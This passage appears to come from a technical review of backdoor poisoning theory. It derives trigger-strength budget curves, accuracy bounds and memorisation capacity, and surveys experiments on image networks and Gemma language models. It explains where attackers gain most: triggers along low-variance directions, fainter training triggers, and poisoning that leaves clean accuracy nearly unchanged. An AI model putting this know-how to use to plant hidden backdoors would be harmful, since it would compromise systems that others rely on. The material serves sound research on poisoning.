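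The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the trucks, adds $\alpha v$ to each one and labels it "bird", where $v$ is a fixed unit vector and $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. The training data then have three clusters: clean trucks at $\mu$, birds at $-\mu$ and poisoned trucks at $\mu + \alpha v$. Trucks make up half the data, so the poisoning rate is $\pi/2$.

Two numbers describe the geometry:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

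$S$ is the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes, measured in within-class standard deviations. The best clean classifier has accuracy $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $S = 1.5$ that is 93.3%. The product $A = \alpha T$ is the trigger strength in the same units, so if $T = 1$, a trigger with $\alpha = 5$ moves a truck by five standard deviations. The trigger is assumed to point towards neither class ($\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = 0$), since otherwise it would also change a clean network's predictions.

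### Bounds for any learning method

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) proved bounds that do not depend on the kind of network. Their attacker poisons images from both classes at a rate $r$. They measure error as the gap between the network's predicted probability and the correct one.

Let $e_{\text{mix}}$ be the network's average error on new data from the same poisoned mixture. Let $h$ be the probability that a clean image lies further from its class mean than a quarter of the trigger's length, measured along the trigger's direction. If the error is the absolute gap, the bounds on clean and triggered images are

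$$e_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{e_{\text{mix}} + C h}{1-r}, \qquad e_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{e_{\text{mix}} + C h}{r}$$

where $C$ is a constant. They hold for any trigger at right angles to the line between the class means, and for other triggers that are long enough.

The denominators come from a worst case. Triggered images make up a share $r$ of the mixture, so if all the network's errors fell on them, their average error would be $e_{\text{mix}}/r$. The term with $h$ accounts for the overlap between clusters, where even a perfect learner cannot tell whether an image carries the trigger.

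At a poisoning rate of 5%, the network's error can be up to 1.05 times its error on the mixture for clean images and 20 times for triggered ones. At 0.1%, the factors are 1.001 and 1,000. Poisoning fewer examples therefore slightly improves the guarantee for clean images but greatly weakens the one for the backdoor. A longer trigger improves both because it reduces $h$. If the trigger is twelve standard deviations long, $h$ is 0.27%. With $C = 1$, the overlap then adds at most 5.4 percentage points to the error on triggered images at a 5% rate. At 0.1%, the same term exceeds 100%, so the bound is useless.

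Wang and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes with 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned, and repeated each setting 20 times. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered points. Wang and colleagues did not determine how far the poisoning rate can shrink as the dataset grows, but suspected that the answer depends on the learning method.

### Two budget curves

Seddik and Seddik calculate the budget curve for two simple models. The curve gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate (ASR) at each share $\pi$ of poisoned examples. They assume unlimited training data and the same trigger in training and at test time.

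The first model is linear. It gives an image the score $w^\top x + c$ and answers "truck" if the score is positive. Training minimises the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is $1$ for trucks and $-1$ for birds. The poisoned trucks lie a distance $A$ out along the trigger's direction, so training gives that direction a negative weight. When $\pi$ is small, the weight is about

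$$-\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,\pi A$$

At test time the trigger moves a truck by $A$ in the same direction, which changes its score by $A$ times this weight, an amount proportional to $\pi A^2$. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to produce the same change, so $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$.

The second model adds one feature that it can learn:

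$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

Seddik and Seddik assume that training has turned the direction $u$ towards the trigger. The squared feature is then about $A^2$ on poisoned trucks and small on clean images, so training gives it a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\pi A^2$. On a triggered truck, this weight multiplies a feature of about $A^2$, which changes the score by an amount proportional to $\pi A^4$. Keeping that change fixed requires $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$.

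In both models the effect levels off, because least squares has no reason to push triggered trucks much below their label of $-1$. In the limit of few poisoned examples and a strong trigger,

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,g\right), \qquad g_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2 + 2}, \qquad g_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4 + 4}$$

Since $g$ stays below 1, ASR cannot exceed $\Phi\big((1+S^2)/S\big)$ in this limit, however strong the trigger. For $S = 1.5$, the ceiling is 98.5%. Learning the feature does not raise this ceiling, but lets the attacker reach it with a weaker trigger.

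Solving for the strength that gives an ASR of $a$ yields the budget curves:

$$\kappa = \frac{S\,\big(S+\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)}{1+2S^2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}$$

### A worked example

Take $S = 1.5$, $T = 1$ and a target ASR of 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$,

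$$\kappa = \frac{1.5 \times 2.78}{5.5} \approx 0.759$$

If the attacker poisons 1% of the trucks, the trigger needs a strength of $\sqrt{6.29/0.01} \approx 25$ against the linear model and $(12.6/0.01)^{1/4} \approx 6$ against the quadratic model. If the attacker poisons 0.01% of the trucks, the required strengths are about 251 and 19.

The limiting formula overestimates the ASR of the quadratic model at the higher share. With the exact weights, which Seddik and Seddik also give, a trigger of strength 6 reaches an ASR of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of 7.7.

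Neither model is the best possible learner for these three clusters. A classifier that knew exactly where the clusters were would answer "bird" whenever a poisoned truck was a likelier source of the image than a clean one. Ignoring the bird cluster, which changes little, its ASR would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{A}{2} - \frac{1}{A}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

and the strength it needs grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\pi)}$, far more slowly than either power law.

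| Share of trucks poisoned | Linear model | Quadratic model, limiting formula | Quadratic model, exact | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 250.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 5.8 |

So the exponent depends on the learner as well as the attack. The better a model can isolate the poisoned cluster, the less the attacker has to strengthen the trigger when poisoned examples become rarer.

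### Does this explain the near-constant poison counts?

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but it explains only part of that finding. If the poison count stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, $\pi$ falls a hundredfold, and the limiting formula for the quadratic model requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger as the data grew. With an unchanged trigger, ASR in both models depends on the share of poisoned examples, a hypothesis the language-model experiments contradicted.

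Two explanations could reconcile them. The trigger phrases may have been far stronger than necessary, so ASR stayed near its ceiling even when the poison was diluted. Or large language models may be closer to the ideal classifier, for which a hundredfold dilution in the example raises the required trigger strength by only a quarter. Both theoretical models also assume unlimited data, so neither can predict the minimum number of poisoned examples below which the attacks failed.

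The proof by Peinemann and colleagues for a single poisoned example requires the example's length to grow in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas on the linear budget curve it grows only with the square root of that size. Their guarantee has to hold for any clean data of bounded length, while the budget curve applies only to Gaussian clouds.

### How well do the exponents fit real networks?

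The budget curves predict that an attacker who halves the trigger's strength in both training and use needs 4 times as many poisoned examples to reach the same ASR with the linear model, and 16 times as many with the quadratic model.

The face-recognition experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a rough check. With the random pattern at a blend ratio of 0.2 in both training and testing, 115 poisoned faces gave an ASR of 53.7%. At a ratio of 0.1 in both, 1,154 faces gave only 44.9%. Matching the ASR at half the strength would therefore take more than ten times as many poisoned faces, which is inconsistent with the linear model's factor of 4 but compatible with a factor of 16. This comparison covers only one pattern, with a single training run at each setting.

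Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on artificial data. For pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they estimated the means and covariance of the images, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. The fitted exponents were close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, which confirms the algebra but does not test whether real images behave like Gaussian data. The smallest poisoned share they tested was 1% of the source class, so the figures for 0.01% are extrapolations.

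An unexplained gap in clean accuracy also weakens the comparison of the two models. In theory, both have the same clean accuracy when nothing is poisoned, because the quadratic term is then zero. But on the MNIST pair, clean accuracy was 97% for the quadratic model and 85% for the linear one. With 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, ASR was 97% for the quadratic model and 15% for the linear one. Some other difference between the models must have caused the gap in clean accuracy, and it may have contributed to the gap in ASR.

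They also trained a neural network twice, once with its features nearly frozen and once with features that could adapt. The adaptive version needed a weaker trigger at every share of poisoned data they tried. This supports the direction of the theory, but they fitted the exponents only for the two simple models. Most practical networks use ReLU units, whose output grows in proportion to their input rather than with its square, so there is no particular reason to expect an exponent of exactly a quarter. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* studies a more realistic architecture and also finds that attack success depends on the share of poisoned data and on the size of the trigger relative to the real features.

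The assumption that $u$ points at the trigger only has to hold approximately. Seddik and Seddik estimate that the squared feature dominates once the overlap between $u$ and the trigger exceeds about $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% when $\pi$ is 1% and 10% when it is 0.01%. When they trained $u$ along with everything else, the overlap was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. A frozen random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically reach only 2%, and the model would then behave like the linear one.

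### Why average clean accuracy hardly moves

In both models, the backdoor changes clean accuracy only by an amount of order $\pi^2$ if the trigger strength stays fixed, because the losses and gains almost cancel. The extra "bird" labels shift the boundary slightly towards the trucks, which puts more clean trucks on the wrong side and almost exactly as many more birds on the right side.

The loss in the source class alone is of order $\pi$. From the first-order weights, the trucks lose

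$$\pi\,\frac{1+S^2}{S}\,\varphi(S)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve, and the birds gain the same. With $S = 1.5$ and 1% of the trucks poisoned, that is 0.28 percentage points each way. The average over both classes would hide it.

An attacker who wants a fixed ASR cannot keep the trigger fixed while changing the share of poisoned examples. At the settings in the worked example, the exact formulas give these drops in average clean accuracy, in percentage points:

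| Share of trucks poisoned | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Along the budget curve, the drop in accuracy shrinks roughly in proportion to $\pi$. In this theory, an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a more conspicuous trigger to keep the same ASR, but the network loses less accuracy. Fading the trigger and adding poisoned examples to compensate makes the drop larger. Even the largest drop in the table would be very hard to detect on CIFAR-10.

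### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Attackers often train with one trigger strength and attack with another. For instance, a sticker on a road sign has a limited size, but the pattern in the training images isn't limited in the same way. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix the test trigger at a strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ and vary only the training strength $\alpha$. They also drop the assumption of unlimited data and study linear classifiers for which the number of pixel values per image is comparable to the number of training images.

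With squared loss and almost no penalty on large weights, their formulas simplify to expressions in $S$ and $T$. Let $r$ be the poisoning rate, $h_\mu$ the average score that a clean image gets in favour of its own class, and $h_v$ the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction. Then

$$h_v = \frac{r\,T^2\,\big(1+2(1-r)S^2\big)\,\alpha}{D}, \qquad h_\mu = \frac{S^2\,\big(1-2r + r(1-r)\,T^2\alpha^2\big)}{D}$$

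$$D = 1+S^2 + r\,T^2\,\big(1+(1-r)S^2\big)\,\alpha^2$$

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The trigger's weight $h_v$ has $\alpha$ in the numerator and $\alpha^2$ in the denominator, so it rises, peaks and then falls. A very weak trigger leaves too little trace in the training images. A very strong one makes the poisoned images so easy to fit that a tiny weight is enough. For small poisoning rates the peak lies near

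$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{1}{T\sqrt{r}}$$

At a 5% rate and $T = 1$, $h_v$ peaks at a trigger strength of about 4.5. Beyond that, $h_v$ falls while $h_\mu$ keeps rising, and both changes reduce ASR for a fixed test trigger. Flynn and colleagues proved that $h_v$ also peaks and decays under logistic loss, which is closer to what deep networks use.

The rise in clean accuracy comes from limited data. The variance of the score has three parts:

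$$\sigma^2 = \frac{h_\mu^2}{S^2} + \frac{h_v^2}{T^2} + \zeta$$

The last part, $\zeta$, is noise from fitting a classifier to a finite sample, and it grows with the ratio of pixel values to training images. If $\zeta$ is zero and the trigger term is negligible, $h_\mu/\sigma = S$ for any value of $h_\mu$, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the classifier's predictions. When $\zeta$ is above zero, a smaller $h_\mu$ makes the signal weaker relative to the noise.

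Wrong labels shrink $h_\mu$ when the trigger is too weak to account for them, because each mislabelled truck cancels the contribution of a correctly labelled one. As the training trigger gets stronger, $h_\mu$ recovers. Flynn and colleagues informally describe the classifier as then wasting less capacity on the poisoned examples, but they do not measure how much it can memorise.

The formulas suggest that the effect is small. At a 5% poisoning rate, $h_\mu$ is between 5% and 10% lower with a vanishing trigger than with a very strong one. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars, Flynn and colleagues calculated that $\zeta$ makes up 19.7% of the score's variance. If the noise stayed at that level and clean accuracy were about 80%, the weakest trigger would lower clean accuracy by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points compared with the strongest. This estimate is rough because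 it combines the formula for one loss with a measurement for another.

### The test on ResNet-18

The earlier ResNet-18 experiment used the same two classes, with about 9,600 training and 2,400 test images. The attacker relabelled airplanes as cars. Trigger strength was the length of the vector of pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At the test strength of 0.5, the trigger brightens each colour value in the 2-by-2 patch by about 37 of 255 levels. Training strengths ranged from 0 to 1.5, and the maximum brightens each value by about 110 levels.

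The rise in clean accuracy and the peak in ASR both match the linear theory. Logistic regression behaved similarly on the same photographs and on artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance.

The experiment used 25 random splits of the data at every strength, so it could detect quite small effects. If accuracy were about 95%, the sampling error on 2,400 images would be 0.44 points for one run and about 0.09 for the average of 25 independent runs. The splits were not fully independent, because they drew on the same 12,000 photographs.

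### Two results from one equation

Seddik and Seddik conclude that a stronger trigger always helps the attacker up to a ceiling, and Flynn and colleagues that it can backfire. These findings are compatible because the two papers vary different things. With unlimited data and few poisoned examples, the linear model in both papers gives the trigger's direction the same weight. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, the change in score is

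$$\alpha\,h_v \propto \frac{\alpha^2}{D}$$

which rises steadily towards a ceiling. If the test trigger stays fixed, the change is proportional to $h_v$ alone, which falls after its peak.

In the worked example with 1% of the trucks poisoned, the linear model reaches an ASR of 90% when the trigger has a strength of 25 in both training and testing. The weight peaks at a training strength of about 14, so an attacker who used 14 in training and 25 in testing would reach 96%. For this model, a fainter trigger in the training images would be harder to notice and more effective.

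The papers' percentages are also calculated from different totals. Flynn and colleagues poison 5% of the whole training set, which is 10% of the airplanes. Seddik and Seddik measure the share of one class, so they would call this 10%, and their 1% is a poisoning rate of 0.5% of the whole set.

The two analyses differ on clean accuracy because of the amount of data. With unlimited data, $\zeta$ is zero, so the mechanism Flynn and colleagues identify disappears, leaving only the much smaller changes in Seddik and Seddik's model. A faint training trigger should therefore harm clean accuracy most when the training set is small relative to the number of features and the poisoning rate is high.

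### Which direction is cheapest?

A trigger's direction matters as much as its length. If the images of a class have a standard deviation of $s$ along the trigger's direction, and that direction is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, then $T = 1/s$. Halving $s$ doubles $T$ and halves the strength the attacker needs on either budget curve. The attacker therefore needs the least strength along directions in which ordinary images vary least. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so these directions tend to be fine, rapidly alternating patterns.

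Seddik and Seddik describe the effect backwards. They write that $T$ is large where the data already vary, and they ran their tests in the direction of greatest variance, which by their own formula requires the largest budget. The slip does not affect the exponents, because $T$ scales both budget curves equally.

The results in the other two papers agree with the formula. Flynn and colleagues proved for squared loss that the trigger gains most weight along the direction of least variance. They then tried 20 directions in ResNet-18 at a fixed strength, and the attack worked best along those with low variance. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Gaussian data at a fixed poisoning rate. They also proved that the trigger's length must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, for the errors on clean and triggered images to shrink as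 fast as those of a clean network. Increasing $n$ from 10,000 to a million raises this minimum length by only 22%.

If ordinary images do not vary in some direction, $T$ is infinite. Wang and colleagues proved that any trigger along such a direction, however faint, succeeds given enough data and a flexible enough learner. They suggest that this is why invisible triggers work.

Their own MNIST experiment shows how far practice can fall short of this limit. They put a 2-by-2 patch in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean digits, and poisoned 5% of the images. These are the results for a ResNet, in per cent:

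| Brightness of the patch (0 to 255) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Accuracy on triggered images | 72 | 91 | 97 | 97 | 99 |

In theory, the faintest patch should have been enough, but the network learned it poorly, and its clean accuracy was 17 points lower than with the brightest patch. The linear theory suggests a much smaller gap. A training problem may have contributed, because even a learner that could not detect the patch at all should cope with 5% wrong labels on such an easy task.

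On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and accuracy on triggered images rose from 51% to 99% over the same range of brightness. These figures are harder to interpret because the patch replaced the original pixels. A patch of brightness 1 is almost black, so it changes most photographs more than a patch of brightness 30 does.

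## Does a backdoor use up capacity that the main task needs?

A network has a limited number of units and weights. If some of them learn to detect a trigger, fewer may be left for the main task, such as telling trucks from birds, and a faint or rarely seen trigger might take up more of them than an obvious one. This lowers clean accuracy only if the main task needed those units and weights.

### Learning a second rule for free

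In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a measure of how much a classifier can learn on top of its main task. They consider two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers that training can choose from. One of these, $h^*$, labels every clean image correctly.

Take $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$. The classifiers can memorise these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of giving each set $X_i$ a label $b_i$, there is an $h$ in $\mathcal H$ with

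$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad P_{x\,\sim\,\text{clean}}\big(h(x)=h^*(x)\big) = 1$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. It can't exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way.

In a small example, two numbers describe each image. The first, $x_1$, is between 1 and 3 for trucks and between −3 and −1 for birds. The second, $x_2$, is the brightness of one corner, which is 0 in every clean image. A linear classifier outputs "truck" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive, and the weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$ classify every clean image correctly.

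The trigger raises $x_2$ to 1. With weights $(1, -6)$, clean images keep their old scores because their $x_2$ is zero, but a triggered truck scores at most $3 - 6 = -3$ and is classified as a "bird". With weights $(1, 0)$, it is still classified as a "truck". Triggered trucks can therefore get either label without changing the scores of clean images, so the memorisation capacity is at least 1. It is exactly 1, because changing $w_2$ alone cannot produce all four labellings of two sets.

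A second corner that is always dark would add another free weight and room for another trigger. More generally, if images have $d$ pixel values but clean images vary in only $s$ directions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least $d-s$. If the capacity for the available triggers is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

### When a backdoor exists

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor exists if the memorisation capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker can create by adding an allowed trigger to images outside the target class. Let $V$ be the VC dimension. The attacker reaches an ASR of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by adding a number of poisoned examples of order

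$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

They also proved the converse, that no attack meets their conditions if the capacity is zero. Those conditions require some classifier to fit every clean and every poisoned training example. Both theorems assume that the trigger leaves the true label unchanged, and the first also assumes that training finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors.

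The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset, which is consistent with the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues measured. But the counts it predicts are far too high. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, an ASR of 90% would take about 30,000 poisoned images if the hidden constant were 1, whereas 75 were enough for the BadNets attack on a deep network. The predicted count also rises with $V$, but the larger language models in earlier experiments needed no more poisoned examples than the smaller ones.

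### Spare capacity and lost accuracy

Memorisation capacity counts only what a classifier can learn without changing its answers on clean images, so it can't measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on those images when a backdoor does change its answers.

Suppose that one clean image in a thousand can have any combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, including values of $x_1$ close to zero. Any weight on the corner now misclassifies some clean images, so the memorisation capacity drops from 1 to 0. Yet the classifier with weights $(1,-6)$ still labels triggered trucks as birds, and its clean accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A capacity of zero rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but one that lowers it very slightly may still exist.

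Another of Manoj and Blum's examples can illustrate how the main task and a backdoor compete for capacity. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch its answer at most $d$ times along the line. If the true rule needs $s$ switches, the memorisation capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because each memorised point takes one switch into the attacker's label and one back. With $d = 10$ and $s = 4$, there is room for three backdoors.

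With $d = s = 4$, the main task needs every switch. To make room for the attacker's point, the classifier could merge a narrow stretch of the line with its neighbours. If that stretch contained 1% of clean inputs, clean accuracy would fall by one percentage point. Training that minimises errors would do this only if the stretch contained more poisoned examples than clean ones.

The same reasoning limits the loss for any classifier trained this way. Let $n_c$ be the number of clean training examples, $m$ the number of poisoned ones and $a$ the share of the poisoned ones that the backdoored classifier fits. Suppose that the best classifier for the clean data makes $E$ errors on them, and the backdoored one makes $E'$. The first makes at most $m$ further errors on the poisoned examples, and the second makes $(1-a)m$. Since training chose the second, $E' + (1-a)m \le E + m$, and so

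$$\frac{E'-E}{n_c} \le \frac{a\,m}{n_c}$$

With 0.3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, accuracy on the clean training data can fall by at most 0.3 percentage points, no matter how scarce capacity is. Poisoning fewer examples lowers this limit.

Deep networks minimise a different loss and may not find the best solution, and their accuracy can fall further on test images than on training images. In the FLIP experiments with the wave trigger, test accuracy always fell by less than the poisoning rate. But ResNet on TinyImageNet lost about one percentage point of accuracy when Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data.

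### A fainter trigger needs larger weights

There is one formal sense in which a better hidden trigger demands more of a classifier. Suppose that a linear classifier must give every clean truck a score of at most −1 and every triggered truck a score of at least 1, where a positive score now means "bird". If the trigger adds $v$ to an image, it has to raise the score by at least 2:

$$2 \le w\cdot v \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert w\rVert \ge \frac{2}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

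Halving the trigger's length doubles the smallest weights that will work. Manoj and Blum used this to show how a limit on the weights can block a backdoor. Let $\gamma$ be the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from every clean image. If training restricts $\lVert w\rVert$ to at most $1/\gamma$ and the trigger is no longer than $\gamma$, then with enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within that limit can give them all the required scores.

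Training then has to leave some examples with the wrong score. The theorem does not establish whether those examples are clean or poisoned, so clean accuracy could drop or the backdoor could fail. Most training methods also discourage large weights without forbidding them, and a deep network can amplify a faint pattern over several layers.

### Thin networks and small text models

If backdoors need spare capacity, they should be harder to plant in small networks. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested this in federated learning, where many users train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the results. Some users were attackers, and their backdoors used rare but genuine inputs instead of an added pattern. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck" for a CIFAR-10 network, and positive tweets about the film director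 Yorgos Lanthimos "negative" for a network that rates tweets as positive or negative.

The researchers varied the width of the image network's convolutional layers and found that the backdoor was harder to plant in a narrow network than in a wide one. In the text network, an LSTM, they set the length of the vectors that represent words and sentences to 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 and 200 and became harder as the vectors got shorter. The smaller models were also worse at their main tasks.

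These results fit the idea that backdoors use spare capacity, but the smaller models may have learned everything less well. In federated learning, a backdoor also has to survive averaging with the honest users' networks, which may be harder in a small model. Measuring the backdoor's effect on the main task would require comparing each backdoored network with a clean one of the same size.

Even the smallest text model had plenty of weights. Its word table alone held about 3.4 million (135,071 words with 25 numbers each), almost nine times the number of tweets. The short vectors passed between its layers were more likely to limit what it could learn. The total number of weights may therefore be the wrong measure of a network's capacity for a backdoor.

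Wang and colleagues also proved that someone can sometimes add a backdoor by changing a single layer. They look for a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights that satisfies

$$\Delta\,x_j = 0 \ \text{ for clean images}, \qquad \Delta\,x_j = c_j \ \text{ for backdoored images}$$

where $x_j$ is the input to the layer and $c_j$ is the change in its output that produces the attacker's answer. These equations have a solution if the vectors $x_j$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs to the layer as there are images. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 50,000. Under this condition the backdoor leaves every answer on the clean training images unchanged. The proof also assumes that a small change to each backdoored image would already fool the original network, and its limit on the size of $\Delta$ grows with the square root of the number of backdoored images.

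### VGG and AlexNet

Abad and colleagues compared four standard image networks and found that VGG was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. With a black square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, VGG had the highest ASR throughout, and its lead was clearest at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up as the rate increased. Abad and colleagues suggest that VGG can store more patterns from a small part of the data because it has the most neurons.

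The comparison does not separate the effect of network size from the effect of how much of the network was trainable, because the researchers froze most of VGG. VGG's retrained final layer has about 41,000 weights for CIFAR-10, while the retrained part of AlexNet includes a 4,096-by-4,096 layer with 16.8 million weights. AlexNet therefore had hundreds of times as many trainable weights as VGG but was still the hardest network to backdoor.

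Within AlexNet, more trainable weights helped the backdoor, which hardly worked until the researchers unfroze all three fully connected layers. But the number of trainable weights does not explain the difference between AlexNet and VGG. The two networks also differ in where they apply dropout, which switches off random units during training. AlexNet applies it to the features before they reach the fully connected layers. Abad and colleagues suspect that this matters but say that further experiments are needed to find the main cause.

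### Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 language models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters to sort news stories into four topics. The trigger was the length of the text, so triggered inputs contained no unusual words. ASR was close to 100% at every size. A clean model would score about 25% on this measure, because the researchers also counted stories that already belonged to the target topic.

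The largest model's clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 91.7% to 91.0% when the trigger was one exact length. Wen and colleagues describe clean accuracy as stable in the two smaller models as well. If the backdoor had competed with the main task for scarce capacity, clean accuracy should have fallen more in the smallest model. However, even 270 million parameters is probably far more than a four-topic task requires, so capacity may never have been scarce in this experiment.

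A test inside the 4-billion-parameter model suggests that the backdoor occupied part of the network. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the values in each layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the classifier's score fell to 0.90 by layer 34 of the clean model but was 1 in every layer of the backdoored model. The backdoored model therefore kept information about input length in its final layers that the clean model had partly discarded. Backdoored versions of this model still lost little accuracy on news stories.

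On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by about 5.6 points. Wen and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring more knowledge are more sensitive to poisoning. Such tasks may leave less spare capacity. The drop could also come from accidental activations, because inputs slightly shorter than the threshold sometimes activated the backdoor, and each activation can produce an error on a clean input. Reporting accuracy separately for inputs near the threshold and far from it would help to distinguish these explanations.

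### Footprints in ten attacks

If a faint trigger takes up more of a network, it might leave larger traces inside. Tajalli and colleagues looked for such traces in ten attacks on four image datasets, using three network designs, with ResNet18 for the main comparison. They measured the input footprint by how much the trigger changed the image, and the feature footprint by how clearly triggered images formed a separate group in the network's next-to-last layer. For the parameter footprint, they looked for individual channels (the parallel feature maps in a convolutional layer) that responded strongly to the trigger or could strongly amplify changes in their input.

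| Kind of attack | Input footprint | Feature footprint | Parameter footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch or blended pattern | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Imperceptible (WaNet, BppAttack) | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or weights | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

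No attack has a small footprint in all three places. This remains true after excluding attacks with an attack success rate below 60%, or below 80%, so failed backdoors do not explain it.

On CIFAR-10, BppAttack changes pixel values by at most about 5 of 255 levels, while the BadNets patch changes some by about 200. The table compares the two attacks' parameter footprints at a poisoning rate of 5%. "Amplification" is an upper bound on how strongly any channel can magnify a change in its input, and "response" is how much the trigger changes a channel in the last convolutional layer.

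| Dataset | Amplification, BadNets | Amplification, BppAttack | Response, BadNets | Response, BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 4.5 | 7.9 | 21.3 | 32.4 |
| Imagenette | 6.2 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 59.2 |

BppAttack, which has the fainter trigger, had a larger parameter footprint than BadNets on every dataset and by both measures. It did not reduce clean accuracy more overall. Clean accuracy was 0.1 points lower with BppAttack than with BadNets on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on the other three datasets. BppAttack also interferes with training, so the faintness of its trigger may not be the reason for its larger footprint.

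Across all 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks, attacks with smaller input footprints tended to have slightly larger parameter footprints. The average rank correlation within a dataset was −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because this correlation is weak and the attacks differ greatly, it does not show that making a given trigger fainter would enlarge its parameter footprint.

Poisoning fewer images also seems to have enlarged the footprint of BadNets. When Tajalli and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3%, the response to the trigger rose from 3.9 to 8.0 on CIFAR-10, from 7.3 to 9.2 on CIFAR-100, from 21.3 to 38.9 on TinyImageNet and from 15.3 to 18.4 on Imagenette. The response to the blended trigger rose on three of the four datasets. The pattern is fairly consistent, though each figure comes from one network. For BadNets, clean accuracy was higher at the lower rate on three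 datasets, so the larger footprint did not bring a larger loss of accuracy on those three.

### Why a concentrated footprint does not measure capacity used

The response measure is the largest value in the layer, so it depends on how concentrated the backdoor is. Suppose one trigger changes a single channel by 100, and another changes each of 400 channels by 5. The total squared change is 10,000 in both cases, but by this measure the first backdoor has a footprint twenty times as large, although it involves only one channel.

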